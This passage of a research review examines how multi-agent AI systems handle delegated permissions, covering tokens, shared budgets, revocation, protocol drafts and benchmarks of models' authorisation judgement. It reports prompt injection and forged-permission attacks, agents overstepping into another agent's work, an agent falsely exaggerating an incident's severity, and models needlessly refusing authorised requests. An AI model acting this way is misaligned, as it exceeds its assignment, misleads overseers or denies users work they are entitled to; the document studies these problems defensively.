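The result also depends heavily on the first grant. When the researchers added one outside address to that grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though every child grant was still a proper subset of its parent.

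### Limits that several agents share

Subset checks compare a child's permissions with its parent's, so they can miss what two children do together. Suppose Lee may spend 1,000 euros on market data for the pay review, and the assistant gives each of two sub-agents permission to spend up to 1,000. Neither permission is wider than Lee's, but if each sub-agent buys a report for 800 euros, together they spend 1,600. A macaroon cannot prevent this, because using one copy does not lower the limit in the other.

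A central balance helps, but only if the order of events is right. If both sub-agents check the balance before either purchase reduces it, each finds 1,000 euros available. Wei and Xiong therefore require an atomic reservation, in which a ledger checks the budget and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. For a budget $B$ with $s$ already spent and $r$ reserved, the ledger accepts a new purchase $x$ only if

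$$s + r + x \leq B.$$

The first sub-agent reserves 800 euros. When the second requests 800, the ledger rejects the request because the total would be 1,600, which is over the budget $B$. When the first purchase goes through, the 800 moves from the reserved amount $r$ to the spent amount $s$. Their sum stays the same, so spending can never exceed $B$, however many sub-agents there are.

A purchase must keep the same identifier when an agent retries it, or the ledger may count and pay for it twice. If the seller never confirms an order, the ledger has to keep the money reserved until someone finds out what happened. An agent that cannot reach the ledger must not spend anything. The assistant could avoid all this by giving each sub-agent 500 euros in advance, but then neither could buy an 800-euro report. A user who splits one job into five tasks gets five task budgets, so Wei and Xiong also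 limit the total that all of a user's tasks can spend.

Agents can jointly break limits other than spending limits. One sub-agent may read confidential files and another may send email, and together they can send the files to an outsider. Muruaga's system records which types of action have occurred in a session and refuses any that would complete a forbidden combination. With a full list of combinations, it blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the cases succeeded. The system has to consider actions one at a time, because two sub-agents that act at the same moment could each pass before the other's action appears in the record. The record covers only one session, so the system doesn't stop an attacker who reads files in one session and sends them in the next.

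### Cancelling a task that has spread

If Lee cancels the pay review while three agents are working on it, their tokens remain mathematically valid. The database can recompute every code in a macaroon, but this doesn't show whether Lee has changed her mind or left the company. DelegateGuard therefore marks a grant and all its descendants as revoked, and checks the full line of ancestors before each action. If a worker was still in a queue when Lee cancelled, DelegateGuard refuses its first action.

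Checking whether a token has been cancelled requires a lookup for every action, which gives up one of the main attractions of a self-contained token. Short expiry times are a compromise. A five-minute token stays valid for at most five minutes after it is cancelled, but a task that takes a working day then needs about a hundred renewals for each agent. Surapani and colleagues add that a token's lifetime rarely matches the task's, so the token may expire halfway through or remain valid after the work is finished. They also expect that users who are asked to approve each renewal will tire of it and grant a broad "remember my approval".

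In Wei and Xiong's design, revocation stops new actions and may cancel one that is under way, but it cannot retrieve data that an agent has already sent. It also does not clear a sub-agent's context, so a sub-agent that has read records 4 and 7 can still repeat the figures after Lee cancels, unless labels on the data prevent it.

### The same permissions for another purpose

For a pay review, Lee allows the assistant to read nine salaries and write a document. A sub-agent could use the same permissions to list people to dismiss. It would need no additional records, operations or recipients, so every check that its permissions are a subset of the assistant's would pass.

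Muruaga's system requires the user's side to declare an intent before work begins. The declaration describes the task, but fixed code cannot judge whether an action serves a description, so it also lists which resources and types of action belong to the task and which do not. To test this, Muruaga assumed the model would fall for the attack and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one. Successful attacks that deleted things or removed users fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and those that altered things, such as calendars or scheduled payments, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still worked, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as adding a calendar event when the user had also asked for one. The dismissal list would get through for this reason. The protection also reduced the share of tasks agents completed by 8.6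 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points without approvals.

DelegateGuard's purposes are text labels, like those a model chooses from a fixed list in AgentCap. A model that has followed an injected instruction can state the approved purpose while doing something else. In DelegateGuard, this gives the model no extra data or destinations, but it can still misuse the ones it has. Agents that communicate through A2A often have no label to compare, because a task in that protocol carries no declared intent, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains.

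### What existing protocols carry from one agent to the next

*Delegation Without Trust* rates nine existing standards and token designs against eight requirements for safe delegation. Its authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, and they based the ratings on their reading of the specifications, not on tests. The table shows three of the requirements.

| Standard | Traces authority to the user | Narrows it at each step | Ties the token to its holder |
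|---|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect (user login) | Partly | No | No |
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No |
| OAuth token exchange | Yes | Partly | No |
| SPIFFE (identities for running software) | Partly | No | Yes |
| Mutual TLS and DPoP (proof that the sender holds a key) | No | No | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Model Context Protocol | Partly | No | Partly |

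None of the nine fully meets another requirement, that services learn promptly when an agent's authority is revoked. The table rates token exchange "partly" for narrowing, which is debatable because Muruaga stresses that the method records who acted for whom but does not itself calculate a smaller scope at each step. Even so, the designs that narrow authority well protect poorly against stolen tokens, and those that tie a token to its holder do not narrow its authority. A company can combine them, and the authors built a small broker that does, but no standard specifies how.

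LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three common tools for building agents, meet none of the eight requirements by default, though none claims to be an authorisation system. This finding comes from running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. In a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent that had inherited its parent's token could perform all of them. With narrowed tokens, it could perform 1.5 on average. That figure reflects the task sizes chosen for the simulation. The more important result is that, with narrowed tokens, a sub-agent's reach depends on its task and does not grow with the company.

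*A2ABreak* (2026) reports that the A2A protocol does not reveal which person or agent started a delegation chain, or which agents are in between. A service that issues credentials therefore cannot tell on whose behalf it is issuing them, and a compromised agent in the middle can keep a credential that passes through it and reuse it later. The proposed fix is a signed token, such as one from OAuth token exchange, that names the originator and every agent in the chain.

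Even the protections that exist are often absent or flawed in practice. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a 2026 survey of 7,973 live Model Context Protocol servers by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. More than 40% exposed tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers the researchers tested had at least one flaw.

### Drafts for a common standard

How much a company needs a standard depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes systems governed by one organisation from those shared by several, where each organisation loses control of the whole system. A company that runs all its own agents can send every action through one monitor and one ledger, in any format it likes. But if the finance agent belongs to an outside accounting firm, that firm's software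 has to be able to interpret Lee's restrictions and receive notice when Lee cancels.

Several groups have submitted proposals as Internet-Drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit, and they lapse after six months unless renewed. Publication does not mean that the IETF endorses them. King, Ramdhany and Liu wrote in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (March 2026) that deployments lack a shared baseline for delegation, revocation and audit across organisations.

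Later drafts propose specific mechanisms. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026) combines token exchange with three other OAuth and login standards, because no current specification defines how they fit together for agents. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (August 2026) requires that each further delegation can only narrow the one before, and that a service can check the entire chain and its conditions offline. The IETF's *AAP* (2026) places more emphasis on revocation and calls for revocations to reach other organisations within a fixed interval, during which a revoked agent could presumably still act. *InterSAGE* (2026), itself a proposal, lists other competing formats: AIP's token chains, HDP's signed steps, separate "delegation grants" and extensions to OAuth. An agent that can read one format may not be able to enforce a limit written in another.

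Small differences in how programs read the same format can undo a limit. The IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), a draft from September, gives the example of a signed document in which the same field appears twice. If a token listed two permitted records in the first field and nine in the second, one program might keep the first list and another the second, and both would report a valid signature. The draft therefore requires every program to refuse such a document.

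## Whether models recognise that a user lacks permission

Tokens, capabilities and monitors take the decision about Dana's request away from the language model. Many agents have none of these, so the model alone decides whether Dana sees 400 salaries. To decide correctly, it needs a rule about what users may ask for and reliable information about the user. Developers write such rules, but the information is often missing.

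### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's requests, and guidelines that context alone can override. The developer is usually the agent's operator. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer authorises a chatbot to offer the car deals in a catalogue, and the model should refuse when a customer orders it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar.

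An operator can restrict users in this way, and it can also give them a little of its own authority. In another example, a shop forbids its assistant to offer free shipping but lets it adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences. In those preferences, the customer asks for a thank-you at the end of each reply and any shipping discount they want. The model should thank the customer but still charge for shipping. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

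If the salary assistant's instructions limit Dana to her own record, she can't lift that limit by claiming that Lee has approved her request. But if the operator wrote nothing about permissions, the ranking doesn't separate Dana from Lee, because both are users. The model can then fall back on OpenAI's privacy rule, which forbids giving out private or sensitive information about people, though what counts as private depends partly on context. A model that applied this rule to all salaries would correctly refuse Dana but would also wrongly refuse Lee. OpenAI also wants models to assume good intentions and to refuse only when a rule requires it, which points towards answering both.

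The written rules for approvals are stricter. Under the *Model Spec*, an agent must stay within an agreed scope until "the original user or developer" approves a change, and any sub-agents it uses must work under the same scope. An approval relayed by another agent would normally reach the model as a tool result, so it has no authority by default, but the model still has to judge whether a higher instruction gave that agent authority to approve. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask the user before it does anything with serious consequences. Asking works well against an instruction hidden in a web page, because the user can disown it, but it wouldn't stop Dana, because she would be confirming her own request.

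Models don't reliably follow such documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published, using other models as graders, and found "significant and consistent discrepancies" between what developers promise and how their models behave. Those models are now old, so the finding is weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

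### What four runtimes pass to the model

A model can't apply a rule about users if it doesn't know who the user is. OpenAI notes that a model used through its API cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. Reid and colleagues add that most language models learn from conversations with a single user and are not trained to track which of several people may see what.

For *SudoBench*, Siu and colleagues traced the code of four open-source runtimes, as of April 2026, to see which facts about a message's sender reach the model. One was OpenClaw, the assistant that outsiders manipulated in *Agents of Chaos*. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner, but uses the result only to decide whether certain owner-only tools are available. The model receives the text of the message but no information about who wrote it. When somebody reported this, the project closed the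 report as "not planned" because its security policy assumes one trusted operator.

The other three belong to the same family. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and restricts which chats can reach it, but leaves the model's input unchanged. SecLawAI adds the Telegram chat's number and the sender's first name to the input, but senders can set that name to anything they like. IronClaw keeps a stable identifier for each user and uses it to separate users' data, but the code that prepares the model's input leaves that identifier out.

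None of the four gives the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions, and the researchers found no check that compares a tool call with what the user may do. OpenClaw's choice is defensible for an assistant that only its owner talks to. If a company used the same software for its salary assistant, Dana's and Lee's messages would look identical to the model, so even a perfectly careful model would have to guess who sent each one.

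### Pairs of requests that differ in one field

SudoBench measures how much better models do once they have the missing information. It consists of 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm with six staff. In each of the 45 confused deputy pairs, two users make the same request, but only one has permission. For example, only the Head of Strategy may open personnel files, so the model should refuse a contractor who asks for one.

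In the remaining pairs, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a document. In 45 of them, the document's author is a verified colleague in one case and an unverified outsider in the other. In the last 45, a verified colleague wrote the document in both cases, but the session's permissions cover the requested action in only one. These last 45 pairs test whether a model mistakes the author's trustworthiness for permission to act.

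A model passes a pair only if it calls the required tool in the authorised half and doesn't call it in the other. A model that always obeys scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. Siu and colleagues gave ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, eight tools for work such as reading files and sending email. They tested them under five conditions:

1. The model receives no information about the user or about authors, as in the four runtimes.
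2. Each tool result has a source label, which names its author and states whether the runtime verified that person.
3. The system prompt names the sender and lists the session's permissions, with an instruction to refuse anything that is not on the list.
4. The model receives both the source labels and the permission list.
5. The model receives both, and a simulated check also blocks every unauthorised call.

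The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Condition | Authorised requests completed | Unauthorised requests declined | Both halves correct | Both halves correct, confused deputy pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 61.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Source labels | 63.2% | 54.4% | 20.1% | 6.0% |
| Permission list | 61.0% | 83.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Labels and list | 62.9% | 85.6% | 49.3% | 51.8% |
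| Labels, list and perfect block | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% | 68.9% |

In the first condition, the model receives the same input in both halves of a pair, so it can pass only by chance. If it makes the call with probability $p$, it passes the pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 25%. The 5.8% pass rate therefore doesn't measure skill. The models mostly did the same thing twice, and in 55% of pairs they carried out both requests.

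The permission list made models much better at refusing unauthorised requests in cases like Dana's. In the confused deputy pairs, they carried out 68% of unauthorised requests without the list and 19% with it. They completed 69% of authorised requests either way.

Some of the correct refusals could have been accidental, because a model sometimes reported finishing a task when it had not called the tool, which counts as declining. When the researchers used another model to check the replies and counted only refusals that mentioned the user's lack of authorisation, the confused deputy score with the permission list fell only from 51.8% to 50.9%.

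The researchers also forged permissions by adding to a document the false claim that the session now had the permission it lacked. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted the claim in 9 of 15 runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 6, although both had instructions that no such text could change the permission list. Six of the ten models never accepted this claim or a forged source label. However, the forgeries were simple, and with 15 runs of each kind per model, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%.

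### Refusals of authorised requests

The perfect block raises the overall score only from 49% to 63%. It can stop a call that a model proposes, but when Lee asks for nine salaries and the model declines, the runtime has no call to execute.

The arithmetic shows how separate the two kinds of error are. Let $U$ be the share of authorised requests completed, $S$ the share of unauthorised requests declined, and $I$ the share of pairs in which the model gets both halves wrong. The share of pairs with both halves correct is then

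$$J = U + S - 1 + I.$$

With labels and list, models both wrongly refuse and wrongly act in only 0.9% of pairs ($I$), so almost every error fails a separate pair. Blocking every unauthorised action sets $S$ to 1 and $I$ to 0, which leaves $J = U$. After that, $J$ can rise only if models complete more of what they are allowed to do.

Adding the block changes which model scores best. With the labels and the list but no block, Grok 4.20 passed 17% of pairs, the fewest of the ten models, because it declined only about a third of unauthorised requests. With the block it passed 79%, the most of any model. GPT-5.4 declined nearly every unauthorised request even without the block, but it completed only a third of the authorised ones, so the block did not improve its score of 33%. This evidence suggests that an operator with a working check would do better with the less cautious model, at least for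 requests that the check covers.

To find out why models failed on authorised requests, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 sort 500 of the failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, with explanations such as "this is HR data", although the user was entitled to it. In another 12%, the model claimed an authorisation was missing when it was not. In the rest, the model misunderstood the task, refused in some other way, or gave a reply that Opus could not classify because the records kept only the first 200 to 250 characters. Among the confused deputy pairs, models wrongly claimed that an authorisation was missing more often (19%) than they refused because the material was sensitive (13%).

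Adding permission lists changed the reasons models failed more than how often they failed. With source labels alone, models appealed to sensitivity in 27% of the sampled failures and misread an authorisation in 4%. When they also had a list, appeals to sensitivity fell to 18% and misread authorisations rose to 15%. The subject of the request also mattered. Among the confused deputy pairs, models with both labels and a list carried out neither request in about 40% of pairs that concerned personnel, financial or board records, compared with 22% of pairs in which one client team asked for another's files. This is a particular problem for a salary assistant, because Lee's request is about the most sensitive-looking one an employee can properly make.

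The scores probably overstate the rate of needless refusal somewhat. The test stopped after five turns, and 15% of the failures on authorised requests with full information were runs that hit this limit, some after the simulated file system had returned an error. Excluding all runs that hit the limit raises the completion rate for these requests from 62.9% to 66.7%. Each result comes from a single run, although five repeats on five of the models differed from their average by only three points.

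The invented workplace matters more. In the second, a hospital with 15 confused deputy pairs, the permission list brought the score to 39% instead of 52%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the scenario, but its direction was the same in both. The ten models date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages don't show what current models would score.

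### When the model has to look up the permissions

SudoBench makes the decision about as easy as it can be, because the system prompt contains the relevant permissions. In a real company, that information may be in a staff directory or an approval record. *DEPUTYBENCH* (November 2026) also pairs an authorised case with an unauthorised one, but the agent has to find the difference itself with ordinary business tools. It also tests whether the agent checks permission before opening the protected record, since an agent that eventually refuses may already have read it. For Dana's request, a late check would leave 399 salaries in the model's context, where a later question could lead the model to reveal them.

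Agents seldom check a requester's permissions unprompted. *EAIR* (2026) placed ten models in the role of a specialist agent that receives a request from another agent in the same company, in 90 runs across personnel, finance and security work. The specialist could ask about the request through a separate channel, which would return the requester's verified identity and permissions. Specialists used the channel in six runs. They asked business questions, such as which financial year applied, and none asked about the requester's identity or permissions. They had already read the protected data by then, and none limited what it disclosed based on the identity in the channel's reply.

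The 90 runs show that making permissions available on request isn't enough. The runtime has to give them to the model automatically or check them itself. The runs don't show how often agents leak data in general, because the researchers deliberately made the system vulnerable by telling a specialist agent to trust its colleague and give complete answers.

Complicated rules add a further difficulty. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that translate questions into database queries when each role may use only certain tables and columns. Its introduction cites an earlier benchmark, OrgAccess, on which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several access rules applied at once. Dana's case involves only one rule, but a model would have to combine three if a manager could read a department's salaries except during an open complaint and except for colleagues of equal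 rank.

### Newer models and an agent's own assignment

The newest evidence is about a related question, whether an agent keeps to its assigned task when its permissions allow more. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) ran pairs of agents that shared a software release system or a queue of security incidents. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own work, but the system also let it cancel or delay the other agent's work. The main experiment varied whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other agent, whether a menu listed the action against the other agent, and whether the menu stated what the agent stood to gain.

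When the menu didn't list the action, no agent took it in any of the 52 runs per condition, although the tool was still available. When the action was listed, the gain was stated and the reward was competitive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed into the other agent's work in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Permissions and assignments were the same in every condition. This safeguard is weak because adding a line to the menu can remove it, and operators often add lines to menus.

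Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to one attack in none of 100 runs, whereas earlier models gave in nine times out of ten. But the two models mostly cited harm to the other agent, rather than the limits of their assignment, as their reason for refusing. Dana's request harms nobody in an obvious way, so a model that refuses because it sees a victim may still answer her. Kanchi's result therefore can't replace a test of user permissions on the same models.

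*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) covers a wider range of overreach with AuthorizationBench, which is built from real cases in which agents did more than their principal had assigned. The benchmark scores task completion and overreach separately, since an agent can do both. In *DelegationBench* (2026), four models exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs over 286 tasks. They did so more often under ordinary work pressures than under prompt injection, and less often when they asked the user first. Asking helps there because the user sets the assignment, but it would not establish whether a user has permission, since users do not set their own permissions.

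### What training can add

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, which turns the levels in a document like the *Model Spec* into habits. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for such training at OpenAI as a process of elimination. The model starts with every possible response and goes through the sources from the most to the least trusted: system, developer, user, tool. Let $Q$ be the set of responses still open, and $T$ the set that fits the next source's instructions. The model then narrows its options,

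$$Q \leftarrow Q \cap T,$$

but only if $Q$ and $T$ have at least one response in common. If they have none, $Q$ stays as it was and the model ignores the conflicting instruction.

Suppose the operator requires every response to stay within the user's permission list, and a user named Dana makes a request that only a table of all 400 salaries would satisfy. No response can satisfy both, so the model follows the operator's instruction and drops Dana's. Taken literally, this rule means the model ignores her request completely, although a sensible assistant would still offer her own record.

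The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and receives a reward for good ones. Each exercise has a simple high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeyed it. A second model writes a conflicting low-priority message, tries it on the model in training and revises it until it works. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, some exercises contain requests that only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions mark as not confidential. The table shows the results for GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model.

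| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Follows the developer when the user disagrees | 83% | 95% |
| Follows the system message when the developer disagrees | 86% | 86% |
| Answers harmless requests that look forbidden, in exercises like those in training | 79% | 100% |
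| The same, in an outside test | 91% | 90% |
| Wins against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

The gains are large and the losses small, but for the confused deputy problem the gains depend on what the operator writes. This training makes a model keep following an instruction such as "show only the records on this list" when a user argues. The operator still has to supply the list, and the training can't give Lee's instructions priority over Dana's, because both speak as users. Even after training, the model failed in about one in twenty conflicts between developer and user.

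Training a model to resist injected instructions can make it worse at respecting what its user authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection. The user asked an email assistant either to reply to messages or only to summarise them. When the user asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have sent anything, but the original Llama sent a reply in about half the cases. SecAlign did so in more than 85%, whether or not the email claimed that someone had authorised a reply. The emails looked like business correspondence, not like the attacks SecAlign was trained to resist.

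SecAlign was also worse than the original model at flagging attacks. On 4,300 real injection attempts, both models correctly sent nothing, but when asked to flag anything suspicious, the original flagged 90% of the attempts and SecAlign only 55%. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and other training methods may not have this side effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a better injection score as proof of better judgement about authority.

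A more direct approach is to train models on permissions. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trained small models to grant or deny a request after reading the user's position in the company. One of the better ones, based on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, decided 89% of cases correctly on one dataset. It wrongly denied 5% of authorised requests and wrongly granted 21% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 erred more towards denial in SudoBench, so training can evidently shift the balance between the two errors. Neither balance would be good enough to protect 400 salaries. This design also supplies the position as a line of text before the user's own words, and a user could try to type a similar line.

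Others want to build the distinction deeper into the model. *Permit* (2026) argues that ordinary safety training teaches one boundary for everybody, while organisations need boundaries that differ by role and level. It adjusts a model's internal representations to match the user's permissions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to decide whether the user is authorised as part of producing its answer. It treats users whose permission is valid but doesn't cover the request as a separate problem. Dana is such a user, because her permission covers only her own salary record. Both methods could help when a model has absorbed company documents in training, because it can then reveal their contents without making a database query that a program could check.

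### Fixed code and trained judgement

The case for fixed code is strongest in simple cases like Dana's request, where the correct decision is a yes-or-no lookup of her name and the record number. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a runtime which accepts a model's well-formed arguments as sufficient authority has left the authorisation decision to an "untrusted parser". A runtime that can give the model an accurate permission list can also check the model's call against that list, much as ScopeGate checks each call against its own policy. The result doesn't depend on how Dana phrases her request or what the menu contains. Siu and colleagues also favour fixed code on the basis of their results, and nothing in the tests of newer models overturns that conclusion.

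A lookup can't settle many decisions because there is no definite record to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. A system that believes all such statements will pay anyone who lies, but it can't ignore them all without also ignoring the true ones. The researchers argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this type without also blocking legitimate requests, because an attacker can always describe circumstances in which the action would be proper.

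The argument applies to a model's judgement at least as much as to a rule, since the model also can't tell a true statement from a false one without further evidence. But it is weaker for permissions than for most other questions, because the company can send approvals through a channel that identifies Lee. The agent can then treat the sentence in the email as a reason to look for an approval there. Without such a channel, the model in an unattended agent has to decide whether the claim is plausible.

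Users' instructions are vague too. If Lee writes "sort out the pay issue for my new people", the agent can't tell from an access list which records that involves or whether Lee also wants an email sent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents accepted out-of-scope requests more readily when they had no history with the user to show what the user normally delegates. When one message contained several requests, agents treated authorisation for one as covering another in up to 65% of cases. A permission check would miss many of these errors, because the user is allowed to do what the agent wrongly did.

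Checks also miss harm that an agent does with access it properly holds. In Kanchi's incident queue, a fixed-code monitor and a second model acting as judge each blocked every action against the other agent's incident. Neither detected an agent that exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take the only available slot. The agent had permission to set that field, so only its honesty protected the other agent. Fixed code that tracks where data came from can catch some misuse of permitted actions, but it would not have helped here because the false value came from the agent itself.

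Models therefore need training even when a reliable permission check is in place, and the most useful kind may be training to carry out authorised requests. *DelegationBench* cites a finding that models judging someone else's proposed action block authorised work far more often than they allow unsafe work. SudoBench supports this, since more than a third of authorised requests went undone even with a check that blocked every unauthorised action. Training models to be more cautious would leave more authorised work undone, and it would add no security where the check already blocks unauthorised actions.

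A permission list in the prompt is still worth having when the runtime enforces it, because it gives the model grounds to carry out authorised requests. With a block in place, the labels and the list raised the average score only from 61% to 63%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 60% of authorised requests with them and 32% without them. If Lee, who is entitled to see nine salaries, works with an assistant that tends to treat personnel data as off limits, a line in the prompt confirming those nine permissions could determine whether the assistant does the job at all.
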